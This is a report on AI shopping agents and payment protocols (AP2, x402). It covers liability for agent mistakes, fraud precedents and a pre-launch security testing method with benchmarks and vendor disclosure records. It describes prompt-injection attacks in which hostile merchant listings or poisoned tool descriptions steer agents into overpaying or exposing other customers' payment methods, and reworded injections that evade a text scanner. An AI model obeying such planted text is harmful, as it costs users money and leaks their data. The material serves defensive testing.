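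The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Most were preparing for AI agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

### Should users bear their agents' mistakes?

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a Consumer Bankers Association white paper, argues that current US law may put the loss on users. The paper is based on a symposium of banks, technology companies, regulators and consumer advocates, but the association represents retail banks, which would often have to pay if users didn't. The argument relies on Regulation E's exclusion for people to whom a consumer has given a card or login. If an agent resembles such a person, "consumers may be liable for mistakes their agents make".

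This is more a prediction about existing law than a claim about fairness. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 Act with giving people the confidence to switch from cash and cheques to electronic payments. It sees the gap as a risk to consumers, but expects no immediate change in the law and thinks none may be necessary. It suggests that the industry write private rules binding agent developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks, much as the card networks already do for their members.

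Card networks offer cardholders more protection than the law requires, including no liability for unauthorized transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association worries that agents looking for lower costs will send payments over new systems that lack these protections. This concern is reasonable for x402, where only the recipient can return a settled payment. A user can reduce the risk by setting AP2's payment-instrument constraint to a credit card.

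*The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, from Consumer Reports, states, "Existing consumer protection laws apply to AI in full." This may not conflict with the bankers' argument, because even if Regulation E applies in full, its exclusion could leave the user with the loss. The National Consumer Law Center, which took part in the symposium, has long argued that Congress should extend the 1978 Act to payments that criminals trick people into making. That would also strengthen the claim of a user whose agent was deceived.

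*The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), from FinRegLab, a financial technology research organization, calls for clearer responsibility for errors and disputes, which it says matters to merchants and AI developers as well as consumers. This is probably right, because a merchant can't price the risk of accepting agents without knowing which losses it will have to absorb.

Cash machine fraud gives a practical reason not to put all the loss on users. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore compare American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show the customer was lying, while British banks found it easier to blame the customer. The British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute the higher fraud to carelessness among staff who knew complaints would seldom cost the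 bank anything.

An agent's user has even less control than a cash-machine customer. The user can set a spending limit and read the approval screen, but can't retrain the model, inspect the pages it reads or repair the credential provider's code. Users should still bear some responsibility for limits they understood and chose. But if they had to pay for every mistake within those limits, the companies best able to prevent mistakes would have little financial reason to do so.

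### The six banks' warning, and what banks did next

On September 22, 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for shopping agents. They said customers were enthusiastic but that the technology was advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Reuters' *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their report: "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests." Customers feared that agents would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose money to scams, and they didn't know who would help them.

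The banks singled out two practices. Some agents ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, which restricted payment tokens make unnecessary. Agents may also steer customers toward payment methods with weaker protections. The banks planned to discuss remedies with policymakers, including disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customer data. They also want systems to work together, and customers and merchants to be free to choose among them.

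These proposals would make disputes easier to investigate. They don't say who should pay for the wrong shoes.

The card networks have shown their position mainly through their products. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reported on September 17 that Visa and Mastercard had released tools for managing agent risk and were working with Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. This work came before the banks' warning, so it wasn't a reply to it. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that payment companies were already pressing ahead when the banks called for standards.

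In its terms for ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI says it "does not assume any liability" for purchases made with the wallet, according to Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Such a clause doesn't remove a cardholder's rights against the bank, but it would make it harder for the shoe buyer to recover money from the company whose agent chose the wrong pair.

Several American banks moved to restrict agents' access to customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi did not let outside agents log in and that JPMorgan Chase planned to block them. Bank of America limited their access while it worked out who would be liable for payments that an AI authorizes. The banks also have a commercial reason, because agents could move idle deposits to accounts that pay more interest. Paying 3% on such deposits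 would cost three large banks an estimated $47 billion a year.

In November, Citi added terms for customers who give an agent their login. According to Digital Royalty, Citi treats whatever the agent does as authorized by the customer, even if the login later leaks to someone else. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings that week and that Wells Fargo followed. Digital Royalty also checked the terms of nine British banks and accounts and found no mention of outside agents.

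Citi's clause about leaked logins may not be enforceable. A bank can't use a contract to take away the rights that the 1978 Act gives consumers, and under the official commentary, a customer's negligence can't raise their liability above the legal limits. A customer whose login leaks hasn't given it to the thief who finds it. By early December, California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

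These terms mostly concern agents that log in to a bank account. An agent that pays a shop with a restricted card token doesn't need the bank login, so the same clauses may not apply to its purchases.

### Chip cards and the move to remote fraud

Payment companies have replaced a weak form of authorization with a stronger one before. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate card. A chip contains a secret key and computes a new code for each purchase, so a thief cannot reuse an old code.

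In October 2015, the main US card networks changed who paid for counterfeit fraud in shops. The loss now fell on the bank or the merchant, whichever had failed to adopt chips. Visa reported that by March 2019, counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at merchants that had upgraded.

Chips did nothing to protect a card number typed into a website. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) shows what happened in the first full year after the change:

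| US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion |

Britain had a similar experience after it introduced chip cards with PINs. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Chips did not cause all of this growth, because online shopping was also expanding rapidly.

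AP2's mandates make a copied approval useless for a different cart, much as a chip makes a copied code useless for another purchase. Criminals can then turn to whatever the mandates don't cover, such as an agent's browser and saved card, or the product text the agent reads before anyone signs. The comparison is weaker on timing, because remote fraud was already a large business in 2015, whereas no comparable figures exist for fraud through shopping agents.

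British chip cards still had the old magnetic stripe, so criminals could copy the stripe and use the duplicate in countries that hadn't adopted chips. Any merchant or agent that falls back to an older version of AP2 leaves a similar weakness in place.

In *Chip and PIN is Broken* (2010), Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues at Cambridge showed that a thief could use a stolen card without knowing its PIN. The shop's terminal still recorded that the cardholder had entered the correct PIN, because the protocol did not reliably link that result to the card's own record. Banks had refused customers refunds because of such records. A bank that receives a valid AP2 mandate should therefore establish which facts the signature covers before it rejects a complaint.

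### Strong authentication in Europe

PSD2 tackled remote fraud by requiring strong customer authentication. The payer must confirm most online payments with at least two independent kinds of proof, chosen from something they know, something they have and something they are. Payers typically use a registered phone and a fingerprint.

European countries began to enforce the rule fully for online card payments around the start of 2021. That year, card fraud fell 11% to €1.53 billion, according to the European Central Bank's *Report on card fraud in 2020 and 2021* (2023). This was 0.028% of the value of card payments, the lowest share since the bank began collecting the data. The pandemic changed how people shopped during the same period, so not all of the fall can be attributed to authentication.

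The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that card payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it. Fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. These groups of payments differ in other ways, but the results are consistent with the fall in 2021.

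Criminals then tried harder to deceive the person who authenticates. Total payment fraud in the European Economic Area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the two authorities' next report. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers.

In Britain, figures from the industry body UK Finance show remote card fraud falling and then rising again:

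| Year | Losses from remote card fraud |
|---|---|
| 2021 | £412.5 million |
| 2022 | £395.7 million |
| 2023 | £360.5 million |
| 2024 | £399.6 million |

UK Finance linked the increase in 2024 to criminals who tricked people into handing over the one-time codes that approve a payment.

AP2's human-present flow closely resembles strong authentication, because a person approves a specific cart and total on a device they control. It should offer similar protection against someone who has stolen only a card number. The comparison is weaker for the human-not-present flow, which lacks that final approval. In both flows, criminals have the same incentive to deceive whoever makes the decision. When an agent decides, criminals can test deceptive text on the same model as often as they like before publishing it.

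### Shops that lost track of what a payment was for

The closest precedent for flaws in agent checkout comes from online shops that relied on outside payment services, and it involves no stolen cards or deceived customers. *How to Shop for Free Online* (2011), by researchers from Indiana University and Microsoft, studied shops that used payment services run by PayPal, Amazon and Google. It covered two widely used shop programs, several large online stores and a software kit for Amazon's payment service.

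The researchers found flaws that let a malicious shopper get goods for free or at a price the shopper chose. The payment services generally worked as their messages indicated, but the shops failed to check all the facts about a payment together. A shop might confirm that a payment had succeeded, for instance, but not that it was for this order, for the full amount or to this shop. The researchers reported the flaws, and the affected companies fixed them by having the shop check every one of those facts against its own record of the order before releasing the goods.

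The comparison holds very well for structural attacks. The x402 flaw that lets a payment for one item unlock another at the same price repeats a mistake from fifteen years earlier. AP2's checkout hash is designed to prevent this, provided each party compares the hash with its own records. Agent purchases also involve more parties, such as the credential provider and the trusted surface, and each one adds another place where a check can be missed because one program relies on another to do it.

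The 2011 precedent covers only part of the problem. In that case, the shopper attacked the shop, and better code could stop the attack completely. When a merchant lies to a buyer's agent, the cart, payment and order all match, so comparing them does not reveal the lie.

### Payments that a deceived person approved

Authorized push payment fraud most closely resembles that kind of deception. A criminal persuades someone to send a bank transfer, perhaps by posing as a builder, a romantic partner or the victim's bank. The victim logs in, passes every security check and approves the payment. British victims lost £450.7 million this way in 2024, according to UK Finance.

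For years, many victims got nothing back, because they had authorized the transfer. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), a case about a couple who lost £700,000 to a scam, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a bank must normally carry out a clear instruction from its own customer, even if a criminal has deceived the customer.

The court treated instructions differently when they come from someone acting for the customer. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe that person is trying to defraud the customer, it must not simply pay. The cases behind this rule involve people, such as a company director who steals from the company. A manipulated shopping agent doesn't intend to defraud anyone, and a court might treat it as the customer's tool instead of a representative. Users could still argue that a similar rule should apply, because the agent gave the approval and the bank may have seen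 signs that the agent had gone wrong.

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of this fraud up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. Firms may deduct up to £100 and can refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable. In the first three months, victims recovered 86% of the money lost in cases covered by the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The number of cases fell by about 20% in 2024, but most of that year preceded the rule, so the fall doesn't show that reimbursement reduces fraud.

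The rule wouldn't help with the wrong shoes, because it covers certain bank transfers within the UK but not card payments, and it excludes ordinary disputes with a genuine seller. Unlike a scam victim, who heard the criminal's story and had a chance to doubt it, a user whose agent acted on a false listing may never have seen the claim.

The equal split is the most useful part of the British approach because it gives the receiving firm, which holds the criminal's account, a financial reason to close that account. A similar rule for agents could divide losses among the credential provider, the merchant's payment processor and the agent's provider. The agent's provider has the most control over how the model responds to hostile text, but a rule that binds only banks and payment firms would not cover that provider.

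## Testing a deployment before it may spend money

Contracts and consumer law determine who pays for a bad purchase after it happens. A review before launch can find many faults while the agent still has only fictional cards to spend from. A reviewer can work in this order:

1. List every role, the company that runs it, and the components that roles share.
2. Choose the threats that this arrangement makes possible.
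3. Rank them by severity and by the money at risk.
4. Test them on a copy of the system with fictional customers, merchants and cards.
5. Set limits that keep losses bearable if the tests missed something.
6. Monitor real purchases for signs of trouble.
7. Repeat the tests after every change to the model, prompts, tools or payment software.

### Listing the parts and choosing the threats

AP2 has five roles: shopping agent, merchant, credential provider, payment processor and trusted surface. For each role, the reviewer records whether a language model handles its messages, which keys it holds and which checks it must perform.

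The reviewer then lists every tool server, database, cache and log that more than one party uses. An attacker who compromises a component gains all of its permissions, so a diagram that leaves out a shared database will understate the danger.

Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a credential provider that stored many merchants' payment tokens together without recording which merchant each token belonged to. A small merchant obtained a token belonging to a rival's customer. Tenant isolation, described earlier, prevents this. A provider that serves only one merchant can remove this threat from its list.

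The catalogue of 48 threats described earlier is a good checklist for AP2. It leaves out some coding errors, so the reviewer should add known flaws in any sample code, x402 software kit or MCP server the deployment uses.

### Working out a severity score

Aviv and colleagues took their severity score from the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System. The score is the average of a conventional rating and an agent-specific rating, both out of 10. The agent-specific rating is the sum of ten features, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1.

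One of the threats they score is manipulated context, in which hostile text influences the agent before anyone signs a mandate. Its conventional rating is 8.3, because an attacker can act over a network without special access and seriously corrupt the transaction. The agent-specific features add up to 6.5:

| Features | Score for each | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identity, interaction between agents | 0.5 | 2.5 |
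| Unpredictability, planning, awareness of context, opacity | 1 | 4.0 |
| Ability to modify itself | 0 | 0.0 |

The formula multiplies the average by 0.97, because the evidence consists of demonstrations and not attacks on live systems:

(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.2

Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as "High". A further multiplier can lower the score to account for defences, but Aviv and colleagues set it to 1, which assumes there are none. If an operator set it to 0.5, the score for manipulated context would drop to 3.6, which is "Low". An operator should therefore lower this multiplier only after testing the defence.

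The formula leaves out how often attackers will try, how much a successful attack costs, how many customers it affects and whether anyone can reverse the payment, so manipulated context scores 7.2 whether the agent is buying a $5 cable or a $5,000 camera.

Because of the averaging, a flaw with the maximum conventional rating of 10 but no agent-specific features would score only about 4.9, or "Medium". A reviewer should keep both ratings and prioritize any threat that is severe on either or could cost a lot of money.

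#### Whether other people reach the same score

A single rater assigned the original scores. The eight outside raters, who came from universities and industry, each rated 15 threats from a sample of 25. They filled in the individual factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands. The bands matched the original ones in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%).

The statistical evidence is less decisive than that percentage. Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement, was 0.984 out of 1, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure, was 0.802, with a 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.978. Only 8 of the 48 threats in the full catalogue are rated "High", and raters often agree when most threats belong in the same band. The study shows that people can apply the formula consistently, but it didn't test whether threats with higher scores cause more harm.

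### Building a safe copy

The test copy should have the same code, prompts, model version and number of worker processes as the real system. It needs at least two fictional customers and two fictional merchants, because a leak between accounts can't show up with only one of each. Louck and colleagues used 51 fictional users, so their tests of leaked payment methods exposed no real person's data.

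Blockchain payments are easier to copy accurately because the contract code is public. In *Signed but Unbound*, You, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran local copies of code from live payment contracts and sent nothing to a live network. Before testing, they checked that the copies of two main contracts produced the same identifying values as the originals.

They confirmed two x402 weaknesses described earlier. The buyer's usual signature doesn't specify who may submit the payment or which order it pays for. Of 26,653 redeemed authorizations sampled, 98.7% used a method that would have let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. A seller's tests should therefore check what happens when an unexpected party submits a payment, and when a payment for one order arrives with another order at the same price.

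### What a scanner finds and misses

The scanner by Aviv and colleagues, which detected the look-alike tool name described earlier, works out a deployment's design and selects the relevant threats before it runs its three kinds of check. The researchers tried it on their own test system, which contained known weaknesses:

| Design | Threats present | Threats found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
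| Isolated tools | 5 | 4 | Poisoned tool descriptions |
| Multi-agent | 5 | 3 | Manipulated context, and harmless-looking steps by several agents that together exceed the user's wishes |
| Marketplace | 2 | 1 | Gradual weakening of the agent's instructions |
| Shared tools | 6 | 6 | None |

The scanner found 14 of the 18 threats, and each of the three kinds of check found at least one threat that the other two missed. With isolated tools, removing source code inspection reduced the share of threats found from 80% to 36%.

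One of the missed threats was manipulated context in the multi-agent design, even though the formula rates it "High". The case in which a $50 camera cost $80 involved the same threat and a similar design. A scanner report with no findings is therefore weak evidence of safety. The researchers haven't measured the scanner's false alarm rate on outside systems, so developers should confirm each finding before they change working code.

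### Two benchmarks with different meanings of "pass"

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests for comparing systems or versions. Louck built AIP-Bench to cover structural attacks and later worked with colleagues to build AP2-WhisperBench, which covers semantic attacks on shopping agents.

| | AIP-Bench | AP2-WhisperBench |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Whether known flaws exist in three platforms | Whether merchant text changes an agent's actions or choices |
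| Size | 33 catalogued flaws, not all with a separate published test result | 494 attack scenarios and 1,050 harmless ones |
| How it judges success | Fixed rules applied to server responses, logs, payment addresses or source code | Fixed rules for data leaks and altered carts, and a program that interprets product recommendations |
| What a pass shows | The tested flaw did not appear in this version and configuration | The agent resisted these scenarios with this model and prompt |
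| What a pass leaves open | Other flaws, and semantic attacks | New wordings, other kinds of attack, and flaws in the payment code |

Neither benchmark uses a language model as a judge, which avoids the risk that hostile text will manipulate the judge too. AIP-Bench can check, for example, whether the wrong wallet address appears in a payment request. Such checks provide strong evidence when the test uses running software, but some of its tests only look for a known flaw in source code and could miss it if a developer rewrote the code without fixing it. Its published summary lists results for five of Louck's 14 AP2 findings, so passing those tests is not evidence about the other nine.

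Judging a recommendation is harder, because an agent may name a product while refusing to buy it. AP2-WhisperBench uses a program that examines the relevant part of the answer. Its scores differed from those of independent readers on 52 of 2,391 responses. In 51 of those, the program missed a successful attack, mostly in languages other than English, so an operator should have people read a sample of the responses it scored as safe.

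The rules for altered carts may also be looser than the user's instructions. One rule counts an item as overpriced only if its price exceeds the user's limit by more than 10%, so a $130 pair of shoes would not break the rule when the limit is $120. A reviewer should set the rule to match the deployment's limits.

AP2-WhisperBench leaves out attacks spread over several pieces of text or several turns of conversation. Louck and colleagues ran it on Google's sample agent, so an operator has to rerun it with their own prompt and tools. The operator should also use some unpublished tests, because developers may have trained the model on public ones.

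Louck and colleagues also tested A-VIP's text scanner against hostile text that two language models could reword after seeing the scanner's verdicts. 79% of the instructions to alter a cart got past it. The checks that compare the cart with the listing don't depend on wording, so rewording alone can't defeat them.

### How much a clean result proves

If an agent resists all 50 attacks in a test, the true success rate of such attacks could still be as high as about 7%, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% confidence interval. If each attack had a 7% chance of success, all 50 would fail with a probability of 0.93^50, or about 2.7%, which is just above the 2.5% cutoff for ruling that rate out.

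The earlier shortcut of 3/n gives 6% for 50 trials. It sets only an upper limit, while the 7% figure is the top of a standard two-sided interval, the kind that most of these studies report. More trials reduce the uncertainty:

| Trials with no successful attack | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 300 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |

These figures assume independent trials that represent the attacks the agent will face. Running one listing 1,000 times reveals little about other listings. You et al. ran 31,800 trials, but all 300 trials of each combination of attack and payment method gave the same result, so they advise readers to treat the evidence as 106 checks.

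Attackers also don't choose their wording at random. A 7% average could mean that every wording works 7% of the time, or that 7% of wordings work every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds one of those wordings can use it on every customer.

Cost is a poor reason to stop at 50 trials. Louck and colleagues ran the 1,440 core scenarios of AP2-WhisperBench on eight models for $7.35 in total. Testing more expensive models would probably still cost little compared with the money a busy shopping agent handles.

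### From a test result to an expected loss

An operator can estimate the yearly loss by multiplying four numbers:

purchases × share with a hostile listing × attack success rate × loss per attack

Suppose customers make 100,000 purchases a year, and each successful attack makes the agent buy $119 shoes when $70 ones would have been adequate, costing the customer $49. The table uses the 7% upper limit from the clean 50-trial test.

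| Purchases in which the agent reads a hostile listing | Successful attacks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 | $343 |
| 1% | 70 | $3,430 |
| 10% | 700 | $34,300 |

The first column is an assumption, because nobody has published a reliable measurement of how many product listings are hostile. The share would probably rise if attackers found the attack profitable. Operators should therefore calculate a range and check whether they can afford the highest figure.

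With 1,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the attack success rate falls to about 0.4%, and the middle estimate falls from $3,430 to less than $200. Extra testing lowers the estimate because it rules out higher success rates, but it doesn't make the agent safer.

The loss on a single day can also be much larger than the average. If one hostile listing influenced 5,000 purchases, customers would overpay by $245,000. An operator could pause automatic purchases of a product after 200 sales in a day until someone checks the listing. Customers would then overpay by at most $9,800 before the check.

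### Limits, monitoring and repeat tests

An operator should start by limiting total spending to an amount it could afford to refund in full. If it gives 200 customers a monthly budget of $50 each, the agent can spend at most $10,000 in the first month, provided the credential provider enforces those budgets. The operator can raise the budgets as it gathers evidence from real purchases.

To monitor an agent, the operator needs a baseline from normal use. Suppose the agent buys something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product in 4% of purchases. That would be about 40 in 1,000 purchases, and chance alone would rarely push the count above 60. A count of 80 would justify a pause to look at the listings, although the cause could be a holiday sale. The operator should monitor new payees, refused mandates and repeated payment attempts in the same way.

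Changing the model or prompt makes earlier test results unreliable, as the camera case and Google's move to a more easily misled Flash-Lite model showed. Operators should store prompts and tool settings with version numbers, like program code, and block any version that has not passed the tests.

A short repeat test can miss a moderate decline in security. If an update raises the attack success rate from zero to 2%, there is about a 36% chance that no attack will succeed in a 50-trial test. With 300 trials, that chance falls to about 0.2%. The operator should repeat the old tests for comparison and add new ones based on recent attacks.

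### How vendors have handled reported flaws

Louck and colleagues reported to Google that a hostile listing could make AP2's sample agent look up another customer's payment methods. Google accepted this as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but said the fix depended on another issue. The latest sample code still had the flaw when the researchers published their paper in September 2026, after the usual 90-day disclosure period ended. Public reports up to early December mention no fix.

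A "moderate" rating is defensible for a leak that exposes private details but no usable card. Developers who copied the sample can apply the login-session fix described earlier without waiting for Google. Google was reviewing the separate reports about false product claims when the paper appeared.

The record for other reported flaws is mixed:

| Software | What happened after the report |
|---|---|
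| AP2 sample code, structural flaws | Google's reward programme declined the reports, and Louck also filed three security advisories on GitHub |
| CoralOS and Fetch.ai | Neither had responded by late July 2026, three weeks after Louck's report, though a newer version of CoralOS had fixed one flaw |
| x402 payment facilitators | Operators fixed some flaws and were working on the rest |
| x402 software kits | The x402 Foundation fixed three critical flaws before their public disclosure, but issued no security advisory |

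Four Pillars, a crypto research firm, provided the update on the 31 vulnerabilities found in the study of 15 facilitators described earlier.

The last case shows why operators can't rely on automatic warnings. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents’ Token* (2026) reports that the security firm V12 found 25 flaws in the x402 code. One of the three critical flaws was that the default client had no spending limit. If the app set no limit either, an agent that signed payments automatically could have paid its entire balance of a supported token to a hostile service.

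The x402 Foundation fixed all three critical flaws on August 18 but did not label the changes as security fixes in its release notes. V12 published its findings on October 22. A day later, the standard tools that check software packages for known flaws still gave no warning about the old versions. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks that used the flaws.

The new default limit of $1 per payment does not cap total spending. An agent could still lose $10,000 over 10,000 payments, so it also needs a small wallet balance or an overall budget.

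GitLab's *x402 SDK Security Advisory* (2026) is a public warning about an earlier x402 flaw. The flaw affects sellers who accept payments on the Solana blockchain if their facilitator runs an outdated version of the SDK. Sellers might not find it by checking their own software, so they have to ask the facilitator which version it uses.

The tools around a payment protocol need updates too. A flaw in the official MCP software kit for Python could let malicious servers steal login credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that several organizations had to repair a flaw their MCP servers shared, which could let an attacker make a server send requests to addresses it should not contact.

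When one organization fixes its server, the others remain exposed until they fix theirs. A reviewer should therefore record the exact version of every component, check whether it includes the vendor's latest fixes, and test for the flaw even if the vendor says it is gone.
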